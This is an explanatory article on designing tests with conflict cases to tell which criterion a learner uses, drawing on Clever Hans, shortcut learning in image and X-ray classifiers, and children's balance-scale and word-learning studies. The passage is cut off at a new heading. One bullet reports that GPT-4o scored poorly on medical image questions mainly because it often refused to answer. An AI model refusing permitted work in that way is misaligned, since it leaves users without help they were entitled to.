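# How to test which of two correlated criteria a learner uses

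## Why good performance does not show which criterion is in use

A divergence test checks which of two criteria a learner follows when both usually lead to the same answer. Developmental psychologists run such tests on children, comparative psychologists on animals, and machine-learning researchers on trained models. Any of these learners can give right answers for a reason its teacher did not intend, so a high score does not show which criterion it follows.

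Suppose a child is learning to say which of two American coins is worth more. A quarter is bigger than a nickel, a nickel is bigger than a penny, and their values run in the same order, so a child who points to the bigger coin gets all of these pairs right. The dime is an exception because it is the smallest of the four coins but is worth more than a nickel.

A *criterion* is the feature or rule that determines a learner's answers. The *target* is the criterion that the teacher, designer or experimenter intends the learner to use, which here is value. A *proxy* is another feature or rule that usually gives the same answer as the target, which here is size. A nickel and a quarter form an *agreement case*, because the quarter is both larger and worth more, so value and size give the same answer. A nickel and a dime form a *conflict case*, because the dime is worth more but the nickel is larger.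 A *divergence test* uses conflict cases to find out which criterion a learner uses. Of the six pairs that the four coins make, only dime against penny and dime against nickel are conflict cases. Both include the dime, so a parent who practises with only pennies, nickels and quarters will never come across one.

### What a high score leaves open

Suppose a test has 1,000 two-choice items, and the target and proxy give the same answer on 950 of them. One learner always follows the proxy. Another follows the target but answers a random 5% of items incorrectly. Both score 95%, so their scores don't show which criterion each learner uses.

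| Learner | 950 agreement cases | 50 conflict cases | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the proxy, never slips | 950 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 95% |
| Follows the target, slips on 5% | about 902 right (95%) | about 48 right (95%) | 95% |

The two learners have the same total score but answer almost all the conflict cases differently. The proxy-follower does better on the agreement cases. A longer test with the same share of conflict cases would not help, since 2,000 items would include 100 conflict cases and both learners would still score 95%. In general, if two rules disagree on a share *d* of the items, their scores can differ by at most *d*. Here *d* is five percentage points, and a modest rate of slips is enough to cancel the difference. If *d* is zero, the two rules produce identical scores.

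Machine-learning researchers commonly split their data at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. The test set is then "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) with respect to the training set, meaning that both were sampled in the same way from the same source. This test reveals whether a model has merely memorised its training items, but not whether it relies on a proxy, because a correlation that runs through the whole collection will appear in both parts.

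*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) sorts decision rules into nested sets. Of the rules that fit the training data, only some also pass an i.i.d. test, and only some of those, including the intended solution, still work when the data change systematically. A *shortcut* is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails on the changed data.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task using at least three criteria: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or the location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once location no longer predicted category. People usually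 classify such pictures by shape, and the designers intended the network to do the same, but nothing in the training data marks shape as the right criterion.

The 1,000-item test at least contains 50 conflict cases, which a tester who has thought of the proxy can pick out and score separately. The star and moon pictures contain none, so the tester has to build them, and has to build them against a particular proxy. Randomising the size of the objects would expose a network that counted pixels and leave one that went by location untouched. (There is no end to the rival rules a tester might have to consider, a problem for later.)

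Until someone has run such a test, Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a model with a high-level ability where shortcut learning adequately explains the result. They adapt this default from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule for interpreting animal behaviour. It is a sensible guard against over-interpretation, but it does not establish which criterion a learner uses. Anyone who applied it to the two learners in the table based on their totals would misjudge the second.

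### Clever Hans

The best-known case is Hans, a horse whose owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, showed him daily and free of charge in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Pfungst (1911) reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse added two-fifths and one-half, tapping nine times and then ten for nine-tenths. He also tapped out the factors of 28, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and gave the dates of weekdays. He answered strangers even when von Osten was away, which was evidence against deliberate signalling by his owner. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men looked for tricks and found none.

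Those observations did not remove another proxy, the questioner's behaviour. Someone who knows the answer to their own question may give it away unintentionally. In ordinary exhibitions the questioner knew the answer, so the arithmetic and the questioner's behaviour both indicated the same number of taps.

Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that separated the two criteria in October and November 1904. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one series, an experimenter held up numeral cards so that only the horse, Hans, could see them. Hans got 8% of these 49 trials right, against 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, but 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the same problems knowing the totals.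 Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or sulky horse.

These trials are an example of *cue suppression*, in which the experimenter removes or weakens one cue and leaves the others as intact as possible. The problems were as easy to read and hear as before, so a horse that calculated the answers should have performed just as well.

Pfungst then tested which sense the horse relied on. He fitted it with blinders 15 centimetres square and had the questioner stand beside it.

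| Could Hans see the questioner? | Trials | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 56 | 89% |
| No | 35 | 6% |
| Pfungst could not decide | 11 | 18% |

The undecided trials arose because Hans strained and tore at the lines to see the questioner. They mattered more with the smaller blinders the experimenters first used. In 39 of 108 trials with those, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had peered round the edge, and Hans got 72% of the 39 right. Removing a cue only partly, as these blinders did, can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion. Von Osten counted the undecided trials as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual sign at all.

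Pfungst found the sign by watching the questioners. After asking a question, the questioner would bend his head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans would begin to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Von Osten's movements were so small that expert observers had missed them. Stopwatch measurements showed that the jerk came before the horse's response in nearly all trials with Pfungst as questioner and in most trials with the zoologist Schillings, another regular questioner, but less consistently with von Osten.

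Pfungst then made the movements on purpose to create true conflict cases. He asked Hans to add three and four and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped fourteen times. Twenty-six trials of this kind had similar results.

The conflict trials answer an objection that the earlier trials do not. The horse's admirers already had an explanation for his failures with questioners who did not know the answer: Hans noticed their ignorance, lost respect for them and played the fool. This explanation predicts failure in exactly the trials where Pfungst found it, and alternating the conditions does not rule it out. When the questioner asked for three plus four in a conflict trial, the correct answer was seven taps, but his posture called for fourteen. The admirers' explanation does not apply here, because the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view, and the horse was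 willing to tap.

### A pneumonia classifier

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report a machine-learning case with the same structure in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on new X-rays from both institutions and from a patient network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

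The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same pair and 0.815 on those from Indiana. Tested within each hospital separately, it scored much lower than 0.931, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, because knowing which hospital took an X-ray doesn't help when they all come from the same one.

Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. The network had learned to detect the metal token that technicians place on the patient, but it didn't need the token. Most individual regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. These results show that the images contained information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. The summary by Geirhos and colleagues mistakenly attributes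 both networks' results to a single model.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers varied the correlation. They assembled training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the trained network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on the Indiana X-rays. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641 respectively. Strengthening the correlation between hospital and disease thus raised the score on X-rays from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise (the 95% interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730), and the network's reliance on the hospital is still an inference, though a good one.

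Newer and larger models have not made such cases a thing of the past. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, and found that even the strongest of them frequently relied on spurious correlations. Other researchers take the target away altogether and see how much of the score survives:

- On the chest X-ray questions in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model that never received the X-ray scored 55.3%, and one system that did receive it scored only 58.2%. The best reached 68.8%, and answering "no" throughout would have earned 52.0%.
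- *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used medical questions selected to need a picture. Most of the models tested still scored well above the 20% chance level without one. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mainly because it often refused to answer.
- Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, showed that on a popular collection of real and fake news a classifier can reach a perfect score from the subject label alone, without reading a word of any article. Models that scored about 0.98 or more within the collection ranked claims from an independent one at close to chance.

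A control of this sort measures how well a model can score on a test using only the proxy. It does not prove that a model given the picture or the article ignores it. The transfer result in the news case comes closer to proving this, but a model can also fail on new material because the topics and text lengths have changed.

### Two different questions

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines shortcut learning by dividing the input into a core feature and a spurious one. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the right answer that the core feature lacks, but in deployment it carries none. The hospital in the pneumonia case plausibly fits this definition, because an X-ray shows the lungs imperfectly and the hospital's base rate improves the guess. The stars and moons do not fit, because shape determines the answer completely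 and location adds nothing, yet the network still used location. A learner can therefore use a proxy that is no more informative than the target, perhaps because the proxy is easier to learn.

How easy a solution is to learn depends on the learner. Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network, in which every pixel position has its own weights. They note that a convolutional network would not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the picture. Besides the architecture, they say that the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation procedure affect which solutions are easier to reach.

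The question "which criterion does it use?" can be about one learner that has finished training or about a kind of learner. Pfungst asked it about one trained horse, Hans. Throughout Hans's years of lessons, his teacher knew the answers he was rewarding, so the lessons were *ambiguous training data*, meaning examples that target and proxy fit equally well. The experiments established what Hans had learned from those lessons, but not whether another horse would have learned the same thing from them, or anything at all.

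Researchers have to control the training as well as the test to find out which criterion a kind of learner tends to acquire from ambiguous data. They plant a correlation in the training set, train the learner, and measure its performance after removing the correlation. Zech and colleagues took a step in this direction with the pneumonia cohorts by keeping the type of network constant and varying how strongly the hospital predicted the disease.

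A particular model can use a different criterion from the one that models of its kind usually use. Image classifiers trained on standard photographs, for instance, rely heavily on surface texture, but Geirhos and colleagues report that altering the training images to prevent this reduces the bias. A hospital buying a classifier needs to know which criterion that classifier uses, while an engineer who has yet to choose an architecture and a training set needs to know the usual tendency.

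## Listing the possible criteria and what each predicts

To build a conflict case, a tester has to know what each criterion predicts for it. This takes a minute with two criteria and four coins. But a child reasoning about a physical problem may follow any of half a dozen rules, several of which agree on most problems, so the tester needs to write down what each rule predicts before choosing the test problems.

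The usual model for this step is developmental psychologist Robert Siegler's work on the balance scale, a task that Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget introduced in 1958. The scale has evenly spaced pegs on both sides of its pivot. While a pin holds the beam still, the experimenter puts a pile of identical weights on one peg on each side. The child then predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or stay level when the pin is removed.

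Under the correct rule, the side with the larger torque, or turning force, falls. A side's torque is its number of weights times their distance from the fulcrum. Four weights on the second peg, written "4 at 2", have a torque of 8.

Children usually get no feedback during the test, because feedback can change the rule the test is meant to measure. In *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007) tested 420 children and found that feedback about their mistakes led children using either of the two simplest rules to change how they answered.

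### Siegler's four rules

Siegler interviewed children about how they solved the problems and worked out four rules:

- **Rule I:** the side with more weights falls. If the numbers are equal, the scale balances.
- **Rule II:** the same, except that if the numbers are equal, the side with the more distant pile falls.
- **Rule III:** consider both weight and distance, but guess when they favour opposite sides.
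- **Rule IV:** compare the torques.

He then designed six types of problem that would reveal a child's rule from the answers alone. This table gives an example of each type and the answer each rule predicts, with wrong answers in italics.

| Problem type | Left against right | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2, 3 at 2 | balance | balance | balance | balance |
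| Weight | 4 at 2, 2 at 2 | left | left | left | left |
| Distance | 3 at 1, 3 at 3 | *balance* | right | right | right |
| Conflict-weight | 4 at 2, 2 at 3 | left | left | guess | left |
| Conflict-distance | 3 at 1, 2 at 3 | *left* | *left* | guess | right |
| Conflict-balance | 3 at 2, 2 at 3 | *left* | *left* | guess | balance |

In all three conflict problems, the left side has more weights, but the weights on the right are farther from the fulcrum. The left and right torques are 8 and 6 in the first problem, so the left side falls; 3 and 6 in the second, so the right side falls; and 6 and 6 in the third, so the scale balances. The rule "the side with more weights falls" predicts left in all three problems and is correct only in the first.

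Siegler calls a problem a "conflict" problem when weight and distance favour opposite sides, so his conflict problems are not always conflict cases between a target and a proxy. In the conflict-weight problem, torque and "more weight falls" both predict "left", so it is an agreement case for these two criteria. The distance problem is a conflict case for the same two criteria, although Siegler did not class it as a conflict problem.

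McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, describe how Siegler scored the test. Each child answered 24 problems, four of each type. Siegler counted a child as using a rule if fewer than four answers differed from the rule's predictions. McClelland and Jenkins also give the requirement as 83% of the problems, or 20 out of 24, which allows four differences.

That difference of one matters for Rules I and II, which disagree only on the four distance problems. A child who follows Rule II perfectly has four discrepancies from Rule I, so the looser cut-off would count that child as a user of both rules unless the tester also picked the closer match. Either cut-off is strict enough to exclude guessing, since a child choosing at random among the three answers would match Rule I on 20 or more problems less than once in a million tests.

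About 90% of the children Siegler tested fitted one of the four rules. Children up to about age seven typically used Rule I, while college students typically used Rule III or IV, though many did not explicitly know the torque principle. The youngest children often fitted no rule. Siegler also found the same four rules on other tasks that required children to combine two cues, but a child's rule on one task poorly predicted the same child's rule on another. We can therefore use a balance-scale result to identify the criterion a child uses on that task, but not to judge how far the child's reasoning has developed in general.

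One prediction in the table goes against the usual trend of improvement with age. A child using Rule I gets every conflict-weight problem right, while a child who has moved on to Rule III guesses and gets about a third right. *A Symbolic Model of Cognitive Transition* (Schmidt and Ling, 1996) lists this pattern among the results that a model of children's development should reproduce. Siegler's younger children did better than his older ones on these problems, so anyone who looked only at conflict-weight problems would conclude that the older children understood less. In a later study of 314 children aged 6 to 10, performance on conflict-weight problems correlated negatively with performance on the other types, and the researchers left those problems out of their total scores.

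### A rule missing from the list

The three conflict problems in the table cannot distinguish the torque rule from an *addition rule*, in which a child adds the number of weights to the distance on each side and chooses the side with the larger sum. The sums are 6 against 5, 4 against 5, and 5 against 5, so a child using the addition rule answers "left", "right" and "balance", all of which are correct.

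A balance-scale problem with 4 weights at distance 1 on the left and 2 weights at distance 3 on the right can distinguish three criteria a child might use. A child who compares torques, which are 4 and 6, will correctly answer that the right side falls. A child who adds weight and distance gets 5 on each side and will answer "balance". A child who compares only the weights will answer "left". The tester needs to record which answer the child chose, because the last two answers are both wrong and would get the same mark if the tester recorded only whether the child was right.

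Few problems separate adding from multiplying. If each side has one to five weights on one of five pegs, there are 625 possible problems. Rule I is right on 66% of them, Rule II on 82% and the addition rule on 92%. The addition rule and the torque rule disagree on only 52 problems. Conflict-balance problems separate these two rules especially poorly, since the addition rule solves 20 of the 24. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015) therefore divide each type of conflict problem in two, according to whether the addition rule solves it.

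A second alternative is the *buggy rule*, in which the child imagines moving the larger pile outwards one peg at a time, removing one weight at each step, until the two sides have equal distances or equal numbers of weights. For 4 at 1 against 2 at 3, the left pile becomes 3 at 2 and then 2 at 3, and the child answers "balance". Each step removes one weight and adds one unit of distance, so the sum of weight and distance on that side never changes. The buggy rule therefore gives the same answer as the addition rule on every conflict problem of this kind, though other evidence, such as how long a child takes over each problem, might distinguish them.

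Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues (1989), in *The Balance-Scale Dilemma*, examined the criticism that Siegler's method leaves out rules that people use. Rule III makes such omissions hard to notice because it predicts guessing on half of the 24 problems. A child who answers those problems by a systematic but unlisted rule can easily look like a Rule III user. McClelland and Jenkins cite a study that tested children who had fitted Rule III on a larger number of conflict problems and found that they were trading weight off against distance rather than guessing.

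The permitted answers can also hide what a child thinks. Filion and Sirois (2021), in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, gave 16 problems to twenty children aged 4–5 and twenty aged 9–10. They asked separately what each side of the beam would do, instead of offering the usual three answers. Nine of the younger children and none of the older ones gave physically impossible answers, most often that both sides would go down. Children can't give such an answer in the standard format, so researchers who use it are assuming that every child knows the beam moves as one piece.

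Filion and Sirois assigned each child to the rule whose predictions best matched the child's pattern of right and wrong answers. They included a "Rule 0", which predicts a one-in-three chance of being right on each problem.

| Closest rule | Ages 4–5 | Ages 9–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 0 (chance) | 12 | 2 |
| Rule I | 6 | 4 |
| Rule II | 1 | 9 |
| Rule III | 1 | 2 |
| Rule IV | 0 | 3 |

This method assigns every child a rule, because one rule on the list is always the closest match. It therefore cannot show when a child is using a rule that isn't on the list. Some of the twelve younger children assigned to Rule 0 may have been following a system of their own, and the three older children assigned to Rule IV may have used addition.

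### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis is a statistical method that addresses two weaknesses of Siegler's scoring, the arbitrary cut-off and the fixed list of rules. It assumes that each child belongs to one of a few groups, called classes, that the researcher cannot observe directly. It also assumes that all children in a class have the same probability of giving a particular answer to a particular problem. The method estimates these probabilities and the size of each class from the children's answers.

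Suppose 1,000 children each answer five distance problems and get half of them right on average. The children might all belong to one class, with a 50% chance of getting each problem right. About 31 would then get all five right and about 31 would get none right. Or half the children might use Rule II and get each problem right 95% of the time, while the other half use Rule I and get each right 5% of the time. About 387 would then get all five right and about 387 would get none right. The average is the same in both cases, but the patterns of answers clearly distinguish them.

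For any set of answers, the model's calculation is

P(answers) = Σ P(class) × P(answer 1 | class) × P(answer 2 | class) × …

where Σ means adding the results for all the classes. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, once we know a child's class, one answer tells us nothing more about the next.

Researchers fit the model with different numbers of classes and use statistical tests to choose among them. They then use the estimated probabilities to infer which rule the members of each class follow. If the members of one class nearly always answer "balance" when the sums are equal and the torques are not, they are probably adding weight and distance, even if nobody had listed that rule.

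The fitted model also gives the probability that a child belongs to each class. In the two-class example, a child who gets four of the five problems right is almost 7,000 times as likely to be in the Rule II class as in the Rule I class. The model treats the wrong answer as a slip and estimates the slip rate from the data, so the researcher does not have to decide in advance how many slips to allow. Hofman and colleagues point out that Siegler's scoring amounts to a latent class model in which the researcher fixes all the probabilities beforehand.

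In *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997), Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas applied the method to the answers of 484 pupils in Grades 7 and 8. They found distinct rules, including some that Siegler had not listed, but no latent class that had acquired the torque rule. The rules of children between stages were hard to identify.

In *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task*, Jansen and van der Maas (2002) then analysed a larger sample of 805 people aged 5 to 19. They reported that people of different ages used different rules, some consistently and others not. Jansen and colleagues, reviewing both studies, report that adding, or the equivalent buggy rule, was among the most common approaches from age 11, while the torque rule hardly appeared. Children who used Rule I or one of these compensation rules used the same rule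 on different parts of the test, whereas those who used Rule III tended to alternate between it and other approaches.

According to Hofman and colleagues, the 2002 test contained five problems of each of five types. The addition rule solves all the weight, distance, conflict-distance and conflict-balance problems in the test, so only the five conflict-weight problems could distinguish a child who added from one who multiplied. If those five had been like four weights at distance 2 against two weights at distance 3, which addition also solves, the test could not have separated the two.

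Hofman and colleagues cite a simulation in which latent class analysis found the right number of classes but gave imprecise probability estimates for classes of about 20 members. A small class with an unusual pattern of answers is therefore weak evidence for a new rule until other data show the same pattern.

### Whether children follow rules at all

Siegler's scoring and latent class analysis both sort children into separate groups. James McClelland built a neural network to show that behaviour can look rule-governed without any rules behind it. The network processed weight and distance separately before combining them. It learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections a little at a time to reduce its errors. Problems with equal distances came up especially often in its training, on the assumption that children have more experience with differences in weight than in distance.

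The network first answered by weight alone, then began to take distance into account when the weights were equal, and later became inconsistent on conflict problems. McClelland and Jenkins scored it repeatedly on a 24-problem test during four training runs. After an initial period, it met the criteria for one of Siegler's rules 85% of the time, close to the roughly 90% for children. Yet the network contained no step-by-step rules, only connections that strengthened gradually. Meeting Siegler's criteria is therefore not enough to show that a learner is following a rule.

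In their 1997 study, Jansen and van der Maas found that latent class models fitted the pupils' answers but not those generated by the same network. They concluded that rules do not describe the network's behaviour. This suggests a real difference between the network and the pupils, but Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, doubt that the method can settle the matter. The method assumes separate classes from the start, and its results can change with the restrictions placed on the probabilities.

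The alternative view is that children weigh the two cues against each other and differ in how much weight they give to each. Hofman and colleagues turn this into a formula with two numbers for each child:

score = *a* × (difference in weights) + (1 − *a*) × (difference in distances)

Both differences are left minus right, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the importance the child gives to the number of weights. The child answers "left" if the score is above their threshold, "right" if it is below the negative of that threshold, and "balance" if it is in between.

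In two conflict-distance problems, 3 weights at distance 1 against 2 at distance 2 and 3 at distance 1 against 2 at distance 5, the right side falls, but Rule I gives "left" for both. On the weighing account, a child with *a* = 0.75 and a threshold of 0.2 has a score of 0.5 on the first problem and −0.25 on the second, and so answers "left" and then "right". Under a strict version of Siegler's rules, all problems of the same type should be equally hard for a child, whereas on the weighing account difficulty also depends on the particular weights and distances.

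The formula can reproduce several of the rules. Setting *a* to 1, with a threshold below 1, gives Rule I. Setting it to 0.5, with a threshold near zero, gives the addition rule. On a five-peg scale, *a* = 0.9 with a threshold of 0.05 gives Rule II, because even the largest difference in distance cannot outweigh one extra weight. A child's answers may therefore fit both accounts equally well. The accounts differ over whether children cluster around a few settings or spread across many, and establishing this requires data from many children.

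Some studies found a *torque difference effect*, in which children behaved more like users of an advanced rule when the torques on the two sides differed by more. Supporters of rule-based accounts reply that this happens only when the differences are extreme. Schapiro and McClelland disagree, pointing to a steady rise in accuracy across all levels of torque difference in the original data. Filion and Sirois found no clear benefit from a larger difference. Accuracy was 59% on problems designed to have a large difference and 55% on problems with small weights and distances. However, their study was small and the large-difference set contained no balance problems, so the comparison is a weak test of the effect.

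Jansen and van der Maas tried a more direct approach in a 2001 experiment, the study of 314 children mentioned earlier, which Schapiro and McClelland re-examine. The children answered nine distance problems in a row, in which the difference in distance first grew and then shrank. A child who suddenly noticed that distance mattered should start answering correctly and keep answering correctly as the difference shrank. A child with a gradual sensitivity to distance should succeed on the large differences and fail on the small ones, whether the difference was growing or shrinking.

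Twenty-six children showed the sudden and lasting change, and eleven showed the gradual pattern. Another seven switched and then switched back, but at a smaller difference than the one at which they first switched. Jansen and van der Maas regard this last pattern as sufficient evidence of discontinuous change. Nine children also improved suddenly in a control series where only the shade of the weights changed, so some of the 26 may have responded to seeing similar problems repeatedly. Schapiro and McClelland reproduced nearly all the results with a network that changed gradually, but a few children changed more abruptly than the network did.

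The evidence for rules is strongest for the simplest ones. Jansen and colleagues, who favour rules, conclude that Rule I meets their criteria for a rule but that Rule III may not be one. They also note that children using Rule II take surprisingly long over conflict problems, as if they were considering distance even though it does not affect their answers. Many young children do seem to answer by weight alone, but it is much less certain that an older child has a single fixed rule. A tester who suspects a child of weighing the cues should predict answers to individual problems rather than to whole problem types.

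### Writing and checking a prediction table

The same method works for any learner and any set of rivals:

1. List the target and every plausible proxy. Interviews and the errors in earlier data can suggest proxies. Include simple habits such as always choosing one side, which caused some of the misfits in McClelland's network.
2. State each criterion precisely enough that two people applying it to the same item would get the same answer. If a criterion involves guessing, write down the probability of each answer.
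3. Write the answer that each criterion predicts for each candidate item, rather than just "right" or "wrong".
4. For every pair of criteria, find the items on which their answers differ. With *n* criteria there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.
5. Add items for any pair that has too few. If no possible item separates a pair, treat the two as one criterion when reporting the result.

Here is such a table for five items and five criteria. "Distance only" means that the side with the more distant pile falls.

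| Item | Rule I | Rule II | Distance only | Addition | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 at 1, 3 at 3 | balance | right | right | right | right |
| B: 4 at 2, 2 at 3 | left | left | right | left | left |
| C: 3 at 1, 2 at 3 | left | left | right | right | right |
| D: 3 at 2, 2 at 3 | left | left | right | balance | balance |
| E: 4 at 1, 2 at 3 | left | left | right | balance | right |

Each of the ten pairs has at least one item that separates it, but two pairs have only one. Only item A separates Rule I from Rule II, and only item E separates addition from torque. Item B would not separate any pair if the tester had left out "distance only".

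The table also shows that "distance only" predicts "right" on every item, so a child who always points to the right would give the same answers. Swapping the left and right sides on some of the items separates these two criteria. Comparing columns in this way cannot reveal a rival criterion that nobody has thought to list.

Pairs of criteria that only one item distinguishes need more items like it. Suppose a child multiplies but makes a mistake on one problem in ten and, in the worst case, every mistake matches the answer that addition predicts. With item E alone, the tester would have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the child adds. With five such items and a decision by majority, that chance falls below 1%.

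## Building conflict cases for children

A tester can turn an agreement case on a balance scale into a conflict case by moving a pile of weights. Creating a conflict case is harder when a child is learning words or deciding whom to believe, because the tester has to make objects or film people for which the two criteria give different answers. Developmental psychologists have two well-established designs for this. One tests how a child extends a new word to new objects, and the other tests which of two disagreeing people a child believes.

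Many of these tests have no right answer, because nobody has decided what an invented word means. They measure a *preference*, meaning which cue the child follows when two conflict.

### What else is a dax?

In *novel noun generalization*, an experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it an invented name such as "dax", and asks which other objects are daxes. Everyday words work poorly in this test because the possible criteria usually pick out the same objects. Teaspoons share a shape, but most also share a size and a material.

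Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones reported the first experiment of this kind in 1988. They tested two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults, according to a grant summary on Grantome. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the first toy, called the dax, as a blue wooden U about two inches square. The experimenter then brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape as the dax but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape.

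These three kinds of toy are enough to separate three criteria:

| Test object | Same shape? | Same size? | Same material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large wooden U | yes | no | yes |
| Small sponge U | yes | yes | no |
| Small wooden object of another shape | no | yes | yes |

Each column gives the answers of a child who uses only that criterion. A child who accepts anything that resembles the dax in some way will say yes to all three, as will a child who says yes to everything. An object that shares nothing with the dax would distinguish these two children.

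Yoshida and Smith (2003) report in *Known and Novel Noun Extensions* that children in the experiment extended a wooden object's name to objects of the same shape, even when these were made of metal mesh or were a hundred times the size.

A choice by shape might only mean that children find shape striking, so the design includes a version with no name, in which the experimenter shows the same objects and asks which are alike. *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, by Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, predicts that children should choose by shape when the object has a name and less systematically when it doesn't. The young children's preference for shape was weaker without a name. The type of word also matters. By age three, children extend a count noun by shape but an adjective by colour or texture, according to the summary in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and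 Spelke, 1992) of the same team's later experiments.

The objects and names are new so that no child has an advantage from having played with the object or heard the word. What children already know about familiar materials can change the result, as it did in two earlier studies that Yoshida and Smith compare. In one, children saw a picture of a birthday cake and were told that a puppet's word for it was "dax". Three-year-olds extended the word to a top hat, which had a similar shape, while five-year-olds extended it to a pie. In the other, which used real names for familiar things, two-year-olds were more willing to extend "dog" to a cow, which resembles a dog in both shape and kind, than to a chair, which resembles it only in shape.

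Yoshida and Smith then tried known names on new objects. They showed objects of ambiguous shape to 20 English-speaking and 20 Japanese-speaking children, aged just under three on average. One object was a piece of green clay that could pass for an egg or a pickle. Children chose by shape when the name belonged to a category that shape defines well, such as eggs, but not when colour or material mattered more, as with pickles. The name must have caused the difference, because the clay and the choices were the same under both names.

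Even with new objects and names, some criteria remain correlated. A child may pick the U-shaped object because it looks the same, or because things of the same shape usually do the same job. Yoshida and Smith point out that the 1988 experiment cannot separate these explanations, since it never set shape against function or kind. Its results show only that children chose by shape over size and material.

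### How the shape preference changes with the child and the task

In many later experiments, the child chooses one object from several. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* (Yee, Jones and Smith, 2012) describes a typical version, given to 55 children aged 18 to 24 months. After calling one object a dax, the experimenter put out three others and said "Show me the dax." One had exactly the dax's shape but a different colour and texture, another matched it only in colour, and the third only in texture. Each child had eight trials. A child who picked at random would choose the shape match on six or more of them only about 2% of the time.

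The preference for shape, known as the *shape bias*, grows stronger between 18 and 24 months. In a review of three decades of this research, Kucker and colleagues report that the number of words a child can say predicts the bias better than age does. One study tested eight children every three weeks, starting when each could say fewer than 25 nouns. Their attention to shape in the test increased as they learned more nouns, according to an abstract in Nursery World's *Shape and the first hundred nouns*.

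The kinds of words a child knows matter as well as the number. Most early nouns, such as "ball" and "chair", name solid things that share a shape. Children who know more names for solid things that share a material, such as "chalk" and "ice", are less likely to choose by shape. Children who start talking late may show only a weak shape bias, and some prefer texture.

These findings suggest that children learn the shape bias from the words they already know. Experimenters have also taught the bias to 17- to 19-month-olds, who then learned new nouns faster outside the laboratory. This is good evidence that the test measures something children use in everyday life.

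Small changes in the procedure also change the answer. Kucker and colleagues give several examples:

- When the objects were soft or bendable, children who had to choose one object went by shape. Asked about each object separately ("Is this a dax?"), they accepted matches in either shape or material.
- A warm-up game in which the child finds a rubber duck rather than a wooden block pushes later choices towards shape. A warm-up with modelling clay and peanut butter pushes them towards material.
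- Sixteen-month-olds in a highchair, where they usually meet soft food, chose by material more often than children at an ordinary table.
- "Some dax" directs English-speaking children to material if the substance isn't solid, whereas "a dax" directs them to shape.

The objects themselves can have this effect too. Smith, Jones and Landau point out that when the named object has eyes, children attend to its texture or colour as well as its shape. This may be because they take it for an animal.

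Kucker and colleagues treat this variation as evidence about how children learn, not as failed replications. Their explanation is plausible, since most of the changes go in the direction you would expect from a child's experience with words and things. But the variation also means that a tester can strengthen or weaken the shape bias by choosing the warm-up, the chair and the question. For example, Yee and colleagues used a flower, a spoon and a duck in their practice trials, which could have nudged children towards shape. A report that two-year-olds prefer shape is therefore incomplete without a description of the task.

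### Two people who disagree

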